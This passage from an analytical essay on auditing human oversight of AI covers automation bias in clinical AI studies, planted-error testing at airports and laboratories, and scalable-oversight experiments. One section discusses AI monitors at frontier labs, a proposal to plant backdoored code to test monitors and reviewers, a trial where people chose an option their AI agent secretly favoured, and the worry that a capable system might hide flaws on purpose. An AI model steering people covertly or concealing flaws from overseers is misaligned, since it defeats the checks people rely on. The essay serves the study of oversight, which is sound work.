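The choice of denominator makes an even bigger difference in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomised crossover trial with pathologists, the doctors who diagnose disease from tissue samples. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted observations. Adopting the wrong prediction harmed the pathologist's diagnosis in 12 of those 120, which is 0.2% of all assisted observations but 10% of those where the AI was wrong.

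The relevant figure for a patient is 0.2%, which is very reassuring. An auditor of human oversight should divide by the 120 wrong predictions, which gives 10%. This is because the harm per patient would keep falling as the AI improved, even if the pathologists became no better at catching its errors. They may have caught fewer than 90% of those errors, since they may have got some of the remaining cases wrong independently of the AI.

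The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) did worse. They first estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample and then saw the AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they revised their estimate to the AI's side of a 25% threshold. These revisions corrected 29 wrong judgements but made 38 correct ones wrong. The 38 new errors amount to about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure did not change that rate, but it made the resulting errors larger.

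Doctors can also reach a wrong diagnosis by disregarding correct AI suggestions. Examiners did so in 16% of cases in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer.

In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 assessments of ear images, and their initial diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499. They accepted the AI's answer in 395 of these and were right 95.9% of the time, but in the 104 where they rejected it, they were right only 31.7% of the time. This doesn't prove that they should have accepted the AI's answer in all 104, because the AI may have been wrong in many of them too.

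After seeing the AI's advice, the clinicians corrected 384 initial errors and turned 46 correct diagnoses into wrong ones. Automation bias could explain only 13 of those 46, the cases in which the clinician had initially disagreed with the AI. In the other 33, the clinician abandoned a correct diagnosis that the AI supported. An auditor who had the before and after diagnoses but not the AI's advice, and so blamed automation bias for all 46, would have overstated the bias more than threefold.

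### The Swedish screening trial

None of these experiments measured whether patients fared better. The largest trial that did was MASAI, in Sweden, and its results favour AI. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in the Swedish programme. In the trial, according to Lund University, an AI system marked suspicious findings and gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* states that examinations scoring 1 to 9 had one reader and those scoring 10 had two.

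*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 women randomly assigned to this arrangement or the usual one. The main outcome was interval cancer, meaning cancer diagnosed after a clear screening, before the next one or within two years. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand to tolerate an increase of up to 20%. The top of the confidence interval was an 18% increase, so the AI arrangement passed, but the trial didn't establish that it reduces interval cancers.

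Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sánchez reports that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, but notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

This is strong evidence that people and AI can do better together under a new division of labour, but much weaker evidence that the radiologists could catch the AI's errors. The results could be the same whether the single readers found many cancers that the AI had scored low or the AI rarely scored a cancer low. To tell which happened, an auditor would need to know how many cancers were in the low-scoring group and how many of those the single reader found without help from a mark.

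The arrangement adds a second reader only when the AI gives a high score. If the AI gives a cancer a low score, only one person can catch it, and the British experiment suggests that she may be more likely than usual to miss it. In Sweden the gains outweighed any harm from this. But the trial used version 1.7 of its software, and in Norwegian data a newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. If the newer version ran under the Swedish rule, the share of those cancers that went to a single reader would fall by half. That would be good for patients, but the single reader would find cancer even more rarely and might look less carefully.

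*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring the ability to catch errors. Four radiologists in France acted as second readers for 220 women, after either an AI system or another radiologist had read the images. Of 1,760 first readings, counting each breast separately, 446 were wrong. The second readers corrected 213 of these, a catch rate of 48%. They also changed 68 of the 1,314 correct readings to wrong ones, a false-alarm rate of about 5%. They were better at correcting false positives than at finding missed cancers, of which they found 20 out of 52.

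Those figures combine human and AI first readings. The second readers had about twice the odds of overturning a wrong reading if it came from the AI rather than a colleague. The final decisions were still less accurate when the AI went first (80.8% against 85.0%), because at the chosen threshold it raised more false alarms than the radiologists did, and the second readers' corrections didn't make up for them. The second readers also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked.

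### When the pair does worse than the machine

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments from medicine and other fields to examine how often people and AI together do better than either would alone, which Gaube and colleagues call synergy. On average, the pairs did better than people working alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

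Within that average, human-AI pairs tended to outperform either partner alone when the person was better than the AI. When the AI was better, adding the person tended to lower performance, which matters a great deal for a duty of human control. Losses appeared mainly in decision tasks, while pairs did better at creating content, such as writing. A weaker partner improves a decision only if the pair can tell when that partner is right. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and used older AI systems, but a growing skill gap should make that judgment even harder.

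In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomised 50 physicians to work through complex written cases with or without GPT-4. According to Sánchez, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, yet the physicians gained almost nothing from having access to it.

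Sánchez's suggested explanation is that a radiologist can check a mark on a mammogram in seconds, whereas checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this directly. The poor result isn't inevitable, since physicians in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* diagnosed more accurately with an AI that made suggestions while they were still questioning the patient. An auditor would do well to ask for the system's, the overseer's and the pair's scores on the same cases. Without all three, a hospital can truthfully report that its doctors improved with AI and not notice that the pair did worse than the AI alone.

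### Whether doctors lose the skill

Overseers need to be able to do the work themselves, both to judge the AI and to take over when it fails. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published worrying evidence from four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible polyps during colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. According to Sánchez, in the three months before the centres introduced the AI, 19 endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they still did without AI. Each endoscopist had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to the researchers, quoted in The Hospitalist.

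The study was retrospective and had no control group. Patients may have differed between the two periods, or between those who got AI and those who didn't, and three months is short enough that the season could have affected the results. After adjusting for known differences, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after exposure to AI, but adjustment can't account for differences that nobody recorded. Budzyń and colleagues replied to critics that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses.

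A larger prospective study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. (Yuichi Mori is an author of both studies.) The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before the AI period, 26.7% during it and 27.2% after. For the inexperienced doctors, the rate was 31.9% before, 39.5% during and 36.3% after, but the difference between before and after disappeared once the researchers adjusted for patients and other factors.

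This weakens the case for rapid loss of skill but doesn't rule it out. The Norwegian study had no control group either, and three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. It also left out polyps under 5 mm. In an earlier randomised trial that Sánchez describes, much of the AI's benefit came from adenomas of 5 mm or less, so a doctor could lose the ability to spot the smallest polyps without any change in the Norwegian figures.

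van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, argue that some change in skill is natural and can be harmless. Doctors who rely on AI to spot polyps may pay more attention to exposing hidden parts of the bowel. The danger comes when a hospital doesn't preserve the skills it needs if the AI fails or misleads. They recommend regular periods of practice with the AI turned off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. That seems sensible even if the Polish result turns out to be a fluke, because a hospital that never measures its doctors without AI can't know whether they could take over.

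### How well the remedies work

TechTarget reported that after the 2023 experiment, Dratsch's team suggested making doctors feel accountable for their decisions, showing the AI's confidence in each of its outputs, and teaching users how it produces them. The experiment had not tested any of these measures.

The evidence is weakest for accountability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias appears to vary in size with accountability, the task and the interface, but gives no effect size that a hospital could use for planning. It is also unclear whether accountability increases or reduces the bias. Sánchez points out that a doctor may be liable both for following a wrong recommendation and for rejecting a correct one. A doctor worried about liability might find it safer to agree with the AI.

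Having doctors commit to an answer before they see the AI's is more promising, but it doesn't remove the bias. The pathologists who changed 38 correct judgements to wrong ones had all made their own estimates first. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-rays, then saw the AI's verdict and a heat map of the regions it was based on. Correct AI feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 points, and incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8, or by 9.6 among students. These losses are much smaller than the 32 points in the British mammography study, but the tasks differ. Neither the pathology study nor the X-ray study reports a comparison with people who saw the AI's answer from the start.

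A stricter version hides the AI's answer from the first readers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This worked better than conventional reading. The AI can't bias the first two readings under this method, though the conference may still defer to it. The method also saves none of the reading time that made the Swedish arrangement attractive.

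*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, concludes that explanations of an AI's predictions don't consistently reduce automation bias and can sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Part of the problem is that software usually generates these explanations after the prediction, and they only approximate how the model reached its answer. Sánchez notes that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction.

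The physicians in Pakistan were still susceptible to AI errors after a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The course may have helped, but the trial had no untrained group to compare them with. A simple warning may also do some good. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a warning reduced the bias that people picked up from an AI, but the participants were 175 university students who imagined that they were clinicians and sorted pictures of coloured cells.

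The French study reports one of the few effects measured in a randomised comparison among radiologists. When second readers knew whether a person or an AI had done the first reading, their correction rate rose from 13.6% to 19.1%. Telling them requires almost no resources, but this has been tried on only four second readers.

Another option is for the AI to withhold its prediction when it is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this reduced the harm overall but led clinicians to miss more cases of disease. They may have taken the lack of a prediction to mean there was no disease, as the British readers seem to have done with unmarked mammograms.

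### What to ask a hospital for

The most useful record would include, for every case, the doctor's judgement before seeing the AI's, the AI's output and software version, the final decision, and the eventual diagnosis. An auditor could then calculate how often doctors caught the AI's errors, how often they rejected correct outputs, and whether their overrides were right. Hospitals that show the AI's output from the start won't have the doctor's independent judgement, which is a good reason to have doctors read the images first, even if that does little to reduce automation bias. Hospitals also need to keep the records well beyond the AI Act's six-month minimum, because an interval cancer can take two years to appear.

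Override rates alone are much less informative, for the same reason as the acceptance rate in the insurer's claims log. Doctors' notes have limits too. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a classifier trained to tell the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's report from those of doctors who hadn't. It did little better than chance, which is evidence against wholesale copying. But this test wouldn't detect a doctor who considers a wrong suggestion, agrees with it and writes it up in her own words.

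An auditor can investigate missed cancers by asking radiologists to look again at the old images. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists did this for 46 interval cancers and judged that 8 had been plain misses and 19 had not been visible at the time. The AI had marked the right place in 16 of the 46. An auditor could use the same method to distinguish cancers that the reader missed despite a correct AI mark from visible cancers that both the reader and the AI missed. A radiologist who knows that there was a cancer will find it easier to see, so it would help to mix in images from healthy women.

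Records can also reveal failures that no individual doctor would notice. Hundreds of American hospitals used a commercial model that warned of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and doctors saw its alerts one patient at a time. Sánchez describes an independent study of 38,455 hospital stays, which found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false.

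A good AI system makes few errors, which gives an auditor little evidence of how well its overseers catch them. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a systematic review of mammography studies, found pooled rates of missed cancers between 0.02% and 0.12%, depending on the threshold. A hospital that screens 10,000 women a year could expect between 2 and 12 misses. If its radiologists caught 6 out of 12, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate would run from about 21% to 79%. The auditor could narrow the interval by combining several years of records, but by then the hospital would probably have changed its software and some of its radiologists.

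## Planting errors to test reviewers

A hospital whose AI misses a handful of cancers a year can't learn much from those cases about how well its radiologists catch the AI's errors. An auditor can instead plant errors, putting known mistakes among the system's outputs to see whether the overseers find them. The auditor knows the correct answers in advance and can plant more errors than the system would make by itself. American airports and clinical laboratories already use this method, and an auditor of AI could copy some of their rules.

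### Airports and laboratories

The US Transportation Security Administration uses software that adds an image of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The screener should notice it and call for a search. According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, the security director at each airport must check the results every month, and screeners who spot less than a target percentage of the images must retrain. The images also keep screeners attentive and in practice, since most of them hardly ever see a real bomb.

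The target is secret, and GAO published no detection rates. It also found the data too incomplete to describe national trends. In fiscal year 2013, nearly 14% of airports sent in no results. Some airports had new X-ray machines that didn't work with the software, so the tests stopped for long periods. Others had old machines that couldn't upload results, and nobody uploaded them by hand.

Even a complete set of scores would need careful interpretation, because TSA keeps adjusting its library of images. It may replace an image that nearly every screener spots with a harder one, and it reviews images that screeners often miss in case they are unrealistically difficult. This is sensible for training, but it makes the catch rate depend on the library as well as the screeners. An auditor comparing this year's score with last year's needs to know which images changed.

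TSA also sends people through checkpoints with prohibited items such as knives, guns and simulated bombs. Airport staff ran about 6,500 of these covert tests a year. In 2015 TSA hired a contractor to repeat them at 40 airports, and the screeners did worse than in the local tests. Officials suspected that the local tests hadn't stayed secret. Officials at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted had trouble finding testers the screeners wouldn't recognise. If an insurer lets its claims department plant its own errors, the results will probably look too good for the same reason.

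One detection figure that did become public is alarming. TheBlaze's *Report TSA screeners failed to detect most test weapons in undercover operation* (2017), relaying NBC News, reported that screeners missed 95% of test items in a 2015 investigation. The items were physical, so the figure doesn't measure how well people spot projected pictures. If the figure came from the government inspectors' covert tests of that year, as seems likely, the screeners weren't the only possible cause of the misses, because GAO notes that those tests also probed the machines and the procedures.

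Clinical laboratories are tested against public pass marks. According to CMS's *Proficiency Testing and PT Referral*, a guide from the US agency that oversees laboratories, an approved programme sends each laboratory five samples for each regulated test, usually three times a year. Staff must handle them like patients' specimens, with the same people, equipment and number of repeats. Staff know which samples are tests but not the correct results, so without this rule a laboratory could give the test samples to its best technician and have her run them twice.

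The US regulations in eCFR's *Proficiency Testing by Specialty and Subspecialty* set the pass mark at 80% in fields such as microbiology and chemistry. A laboratory that scores lower in two consecutive rounds, or in two out of three, counts as unsuccessful. The first time this happens, it may only need training and technical help. After repeated failure, it can lose the right to perform the test until it finds the cause and passes two consecutive rounds. The penalties for cheating are heavier. A laboratory that sends its test samples to another laboratory can lose its certificate, and its director can lose the right to run any laboratory for two years.

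With only five samples, however, a laboratory that gets 30% of all samples wrong still has a 53% chance of getting at least four right. Over a year of three rounds, it has only about a 46% chance of failing at least two.

The rules for Pap smears, which screen for cervical cancer, require each person who reads the slides to take a test at least once a year. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) required a score of 90% on ten slides, and a reader who failed had to take another test within 45 days. After a second failure, the laboratory had to retrain her and re-examine every slide she read until she passed a test of 20 slides. This would be a good sanction for an AI overseer, because re-examining the slides protects patients immediately, whereas retraining alone would leave a weak reader's work unchecked in the meantime.

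Under another laboratory rule, if the laboratories disagree too much about a sample, the programme doesn't grade it, and everyone gets what CMS calls an "artificial score" of 100%. CMS warns laboratories that the score doesn't reflect their performance and tells them to verify their accuracy some other way. This rule should worry an auditor, because the same practice in an audit of AI would give overseers full marks wherever nobody knew the right answer.

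### Planted flaws at AI companies

The airport and laboratory tests are the precedents for a proposal in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), published in November by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. In the paper, "handoff" means the gradual transfer of AI research, including its review and major decisions, from people to AI agents. The paper proposes that companies plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, throughout their agents' activity and report the share that both the AI monitors and the human reviewers miss. For decisions reserved for people, such as whether to deploy a model, it proposes counting how many deliberately flawed proposals people override.

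People do little of this review, and almost nobody has measured how well they do it. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and people read about 50. Apollo has planted failures in agents' work to test monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of this kind for human reviewers. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) also recommend measuring how many planted errors reviewers detect, as a way to recognise "fictional human oversight", in which a reviewer has the job but lacks the time, evidence or authority to do it.

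Reading 50 of 100,000 flags means reading one in 2,000. AI filters help choose the 50, so a flag for a serious flaw has a better chance of being read, but it could still go unread. The proposal counts flaws that "bypass" both monitors and people, so a flag alone might be enough for a company to count the flaw as caught. It would be safer to count a flaw as caught only if something then stopped it, and to record which layer did. Otherwise, a company with excellent monitors could report a tiny miss rate even if its human reviewers contributed nothing.

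Pistillo and colleagues describe people as the last line of defence against what the monitors miss, but dedicated reviewers have little chance to catch those flaws if they read only what the monitors have flagged. Reviewers can even reduce the number of flaws the company stops. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of planted flaws, and the company acts on a flag only if a reviewer agrees. If she reads every flag and recognises 44% of the flaws she sees, the company stops only about 40% of the planted flaws.

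The case for testing reserved decisions rests partly on a trial in which people chose, 86% of the time, the option their AI agent secretly favoured. This may reflect rubber-stamping, but the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often people would have chosen the same option unaided. Pistillo and colleagues concede that tests with planted flaws plausibly overstate how often reviewers catch real ones, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

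### Separating skill from suspicion

A reviewer can raise her catch rate by flagging more outputs, without getting any better at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) uses signal detection theory to separate an overseer's sensitivity, which is how well she can detect errors, from her response bias, which is how readily she reports one on given evidence. The paper also counts unfair outputs as errors, but an auditor has to choose a standard of fairness before planting an unfair decision.

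Imagine that every output makes the reviewer suspicious to some degree. Wrong outputs make her more suspicious on average, but some right ones look odd and some wrong ones look fine. She flags everything above a certain level of suspicion, which is her criterion. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for right and for wrong outputs, her sensitivity is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations:

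*d'* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Here *H* is the catch rate and *F* is the false-alarm rate. The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(84%) is about 1 and *z*(16%) is about −1. A reviewer with a *d'* of 0 can't tell wrong outputs from right ones at all.

One reviewer might catch 84% of errors with 50% false alarms, and another 50% of errors with 16% false alarms. Both have a *d'* of about 1. They are equally good at the job, and the first is simply more suspicious. The formula for the criterion, measured from the midpoint between the two peaks, is

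*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A positive value means that the reviewer is reluctant to flag. It is −0.5 for the suspicious reviewer and +0.5 for the trusting one.

Auditors can find real figures in *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, July 2026), a study of an AI system that scores teaching videos. Twelve experts scored 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten aspects of teaching before seeing the AI's scores. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, marked how far they agreed with each score, and could revise their own. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with false ones at least two points away. They told the experts to verify the scores and not copy them, because the AI could be wrong, but didn't mention the planted errors.

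The experts caught 44% of the 26 planted errors, where a catch meant clearly disagreeing with the false score. They also disagreed with 10% of the scores that the AI had got right to within one point. Since *z*(44%) is −0.15 and *z*(10%) is −1.28, their *d'* was about 1.13 and their criterion about +0.72. They had a modest ability to spot errors and leaned towards accepting the AI's scores.

The bell curves fit these experts quite well. A *d'* of 1.13 implies that they should be more suspicious of a wrong score than of a right one about 79% of the time, and Dong and colleagues measured 77%.

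Bigger errors were easier to catch. The experts caught 29% of the false scores that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. If the false-alarm rate stays at 10%, *d'* rises from 0.73 to 1.05 to 1.41. A catch rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the auditor also reports how large the errors were.

The researchers made the test easier than real oversight by dropping eight of the 34 errors they had planted, either because the experts had no clear consensus or because spotting the error took knowledge from outside the video. A skill gap would do the most harm where reviewers lack knowledge. The AI was only about as accurate as the median expert, so the study doesn't show what happens when a system is much better than its reviewers. A single researcher who had read the AI's comments decided the right answers. This is a weakness, but the *d'*-like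 measure of 77% hardly changed when the researchers used the experts' blind scores instead.

Dong and colleagues also found that the experts changed their own scores in only 21% of judgements on planted errors and 17% of those on correct outputs. They conclude that people often recognise a bad output without acting on it. That may be too harsh, because the experts had already given their scores, and one who disagreed with the AI could sensibly keep hers. In a workplace where the AI's answer stands unless somebody rejects it, the auditor needs to record both whether the reviewer doubts the answer and whether she rejects it.

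### When overrides help

In the earlier calculation, the overseer replaced every flagged output with her own answer, which could be right even if she was wrong to flag the output. In many decisions, this isn't possible. When the only answers are yes and no, for example, a reviewer who rejects a correct yes is left with an incorrect no.

Suppose such a system is wrong at a rate *e*. The reviewer fixes a share *eH* of all outputs and spoils a share (1 − *e*)*F*, so her net gain is

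*eH* − (1 − *e*)*F*

Setting this to zero gives the break-even error rate:

*e* = *F* / (*H* + *F*)

Reviewers with the EduPanel experts' rates would break even at 0.10 / 0.54, or about 18.5%. With a 5% error rate, 50 outputs in every 1,000 are wrong. The reviewers fix 22 of them and spoil 95 of the 950 correct ones, so there are now 123 errors, a net loss of 73 correct answers. (The videos had five-point scores, so this is an illustration and not a result of the study.)

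| Size of planted error | Catch rate | *d'* | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% | 0.73 | 26% |
| 3 points | 41% | 1.05 | 20% |
| 4 points | 55% | 1.41 | 15% |
| All | 44% | 1.13 | 18.5% |

A better system may also make subtler errors, which would raise the break-even rate just as the error rate falls.

Reviewers would gain little by flagging only the outputs they are surest are wrong. With a *d'* of 1.13 and a system that is wrong 5% of the time, they would do best by flagging about 2% of the wrong outputs and fewer than 0.1% of the right ones. That would gain them about a third of one correct answer per 1,000 outputs, though the exact figure isn't reliable because it comes from the far tails of the bell curves. This is awkward for a duty of human control, because if accuracy is all that matters, a reviewer who approves nearly everything may be doing the best she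 can.

These results assume that every flag replaces the output and that all errors do equal harm. A cautious company would instead send flagged outputs to a second reviewer. Suppose the second reviewer has the same rates as the first and judges independently, and the company changes an output only if both reject it. On average, she confirms 9.7 of the 22 real errors and 9.5 of the 95 false alarms. This eliminates the loss of 73 answers and lowers the break-even rate to about 4.9%. But the pair catches only 19% of the system's errors, which is a serious drawback if any of those errors are dangerous.

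The two reviewers may also make the same mistakes, as may the two people who must confirm a face match under Article 14. If the second reviewer confirms 30% of the false alarms, the pair changes about 28 correct answers to wrong ones and fixes only 10 errors. A specialist who confirmed 90% of the real errors and only 5% of the false alarms would turn that loss into a gain of about 15 correct answers per 1,000.

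The assumption that both kinds of mistake do equal harm matters even more. Suppose an uncaught error does *k* times as much harm as a spoiled correct answer. Single reviewers are then worth having if *k* is greater than (1 − *e*)*F* / *eH*. For the system with a 5% error rate, that threshold is about 4.3, which many uses of AI easily exceed. For example, rejecting a harmless code change may waste an engineer's afternoon, but missing a hidden backdoor could expose every customer's records. The threshold rises as the system improves, to about 23 at an error rate of 1%. An auditor who concludes that overrides do more good than harm should state the value of *k*, because a company could otherwise pick whatever value makes its reviewers look worthwhile.

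### How many errors to plant

Suppose an auditor wants to show that a reviewer misses fewer than 5% of errors. If her true miss rate were exactly 5%, she would catch *n* planted errors in a row with probability 0.95 to the power *n*. This probability first drops below 5% when *n* is 59, so she must catch 59 in a row to show, at 95% confidence, that her miss rate is below 5%. If she misses one, she must catch 92 out of 93. Showing a miss rate below 1% takes 299 catches in a row.

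A short test like this would fail many good reviewers. One who misses only 2% of errors has a 30% chance of catching 59 in a row. A longer test that allows for some misses is fairer. The claim that handlers catch at least 80% of wrong decisions is less demanding, and an auditor could support it with 45 catches out of 50. To show that false alarms are below 10%, the auditor also needs outputs known to be right, and 29 in a row without a flag would be enough. The system's ordinary outputs can't be used for this unless somebody has checked them first.

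All of this assumes that the trials are independent. The EduPanel study collected 312 judgements on planted errors, but they came from 12 people judging the same 26 errors, so they carry much less information than 312 independent trials would. Similarly, 59 catches by 59 different handlers are evidence about the department, but almost none about any individual handler.

Planting two errors a day, an auditor would need about six working weeks to reach 59, and the developer may update the system in the meantime. For the Anthropic reviewers who read 50 transcripts a week, 59 planted flaws would fill more than a week's reading. Planting errors more densely is quicker, but reviewers who keep finding errors will probably become more suspicious, so their catch rate will overstate their normal performance. The EduPanel researchers at first altered more than a quarter of the scores, a far higher error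 rate than most companies would tolerate from a real system. An auditor could vary the density and check whether the false-alarm rate changes with it.

A planted error must also do no harm if a reviewer misses it. The gun on the airport screen isn't in the bag, so missing it endangers nobody. But if a claims handler approves a planted payout, the software has to block the payment. If the software can't do that, the auditor has to run the test away from live work, as Spain's AI agency recommends for its forced errors, and accept that the reviewers will know they are being tested.

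### Errors nobody thought to plant

The main objection to this method is that people can plant only errors they can conceive of, while a system more skilled than they are may make subtler ones. Suppose reviewers catch 44 of 100 planted errors and also find 22 real ones. The auditor may assume that they caught 44% of the real errors too, and so estimate that there are 50 in total, with 28 still hidden. But if the reviewers caught only 10% of the real errors, there are 220 in total, with 198 still hidden. The auditor cannot tell from the planted errors which estimate is right.

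EduPanel contains a small example of the problem. One biology video placed DNA copying at the wrong stage of cell division. The AI noticed the error, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one said they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The experts would probably have missed the same mistake if the AI had made it, and they would have been unlikely to think of planting it.

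AI reviewers also miss errors, which matters because companies rely on them to read what people can't. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to nine versions of general AI models and two commercial review tools. The models found nearly all of the first set of errors, so Litvak made the errors subtler, partly by deleting important information. The best system caught 71 of the new errors and the worst caught 30.

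Together, the systems caught 93 of the 100 planted errors, but running the same model three times found no extra ones. This suggests that a second AI reviewer helps an auditor much more if it is a different model. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statements on whether the researchers had registered their plans in advance and reported all their measures, and no system flagged their absence. A test that planted only false statements would not have revealed this weakness.

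The runs date from March to June 2026, and newer models may do better. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so nobody can calculate a *d'* for these systems. The best one made 512 comments on the ten papers. It found 71 planted errors, so hundreds of the comments must have concerned something else. Those may be good criticisms of the original papers or nonsense. A person who relied on this system would have to check about 50 comments per paper.

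Also, no one knows how closely the planted errors resemble the ones psychologists make. Litvak considers correcting the error count, so that if reviewers catch only 10% of a certain type, the estimate is ten times the number they found. This doesn't work for a type that no reviewer ever catches, because it means dividing by zero.

One reply to the objection is to have a stronger model write the errors. It can take a correct piece of work, break one step and record the change, so the auditor knows the right answer without having to find it. This should produce subtler errors than most people could invent. Litvak built the benchmark with help from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and still needed several attempts to make it hard enough. Somebody also has to confirm that each change is an error, and Litvak checked only some of the changes by hand. A bigger difficulty is that a model's deliberate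 errors may not resemble its accidental ones. The most capable system also has no stronger model to write its test, and letting it write its own would be unwise if the worry is that it hides flaws on purpose.

Past errors that came to light late are more realistic than invented ones, because a system made them and people missed them. An insurer could collect wrong decisions that customers overturned on appeal, remove the names and dates, and give them to handlers who haven't seen them. The selection is still biased, because it includes only errors that somebody eventually noticed, and the errors come from an older version of the system. Even so, they are probably the best material available to most companies, and they cost little to keep.

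Outside specialists can fill gaps in the reviewers' knowledge. A biologist would have thought to plant the DNA error, and an oral examination might have revealed that the experts didn't know the subject. Some specialists may still know more than the system about narrow subjects for some time after it has overtaken the ordinary reviewer.

None of these replies fully answers the objection, but it weakens the evidence from passed tests more than the evidence from failed ones. Reviewers who miss obvious planted errors are unlikely to catch subtle real ones, so a failed test is strong evidence against a claim of human control. A passed test supports the claim only for errors like those in the test. The auditor can learn a little more by comparing how often reviewers catch planted errors with how often they catch the system's own known mistakes. Dong and colleagues left out of their error-detection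 analysis six cases in which the AI's unaltered score was more than a point off. Six is too few to settle anything, but an auditor should keep such cases and report them separately.

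## Weak-to-strong training experiments

Planted errors show how reviewers handle mistakes that somebody thought of. To learn how they handle a more skilled system's own mistakes, an auditor needs people who know the right answers and don't tell the reviewers. In 2021 the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed an experiment of this kind, called sandwiching because the AI model's ability at the task lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts supervise the model however they like, but they may not consult the experts or read their work. The experts mark the results at the end.

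In the example of the shopkeeper who reads no Japanese, a translator would mark the letters afterwards. The auditor could then score the shopkeeper's oversight across the skill gap by counting the errors caught and the good sentences spoiled.

The non-experts work until they are convinced that the model is reliable, and the experts then check whether they were right. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, expect researchers to repeat this cycle with better methods until one works the first time, without help from the experts. Their own experiment was a simplified version that used existing answer keys in place of the experts. Participants chatted with a language model while answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and QuALITY, a reading test with stories of about 5,000 words. They had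 only five minutes per QuALITY question, too little to read the story.

| Average accuracy | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Best result for the model alone | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model closed about 40% of the gap between the model and the experts on exam questions, and 37% on timed reading. But the researchers revealed the right answer after each question, which nobody could do for real overseers of a superhuman system. They also excluded one of the five participants in each of the two groups for beating the model unaided. The participants were also overconfident. When their combined votes gave 99% confidence in an exam answer, that answer was right only 81% of the time.

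It is also unclear how much of the gain came from catching the model's errors. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that on exam questions, participants did worse when they had more than one turn of conversation with the model. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations. But the pattern also fits participants answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. This strategy can outperform both the person and the model working alone without anyone detecting an error, but it stops working once the model can correctly answer every question the person can.

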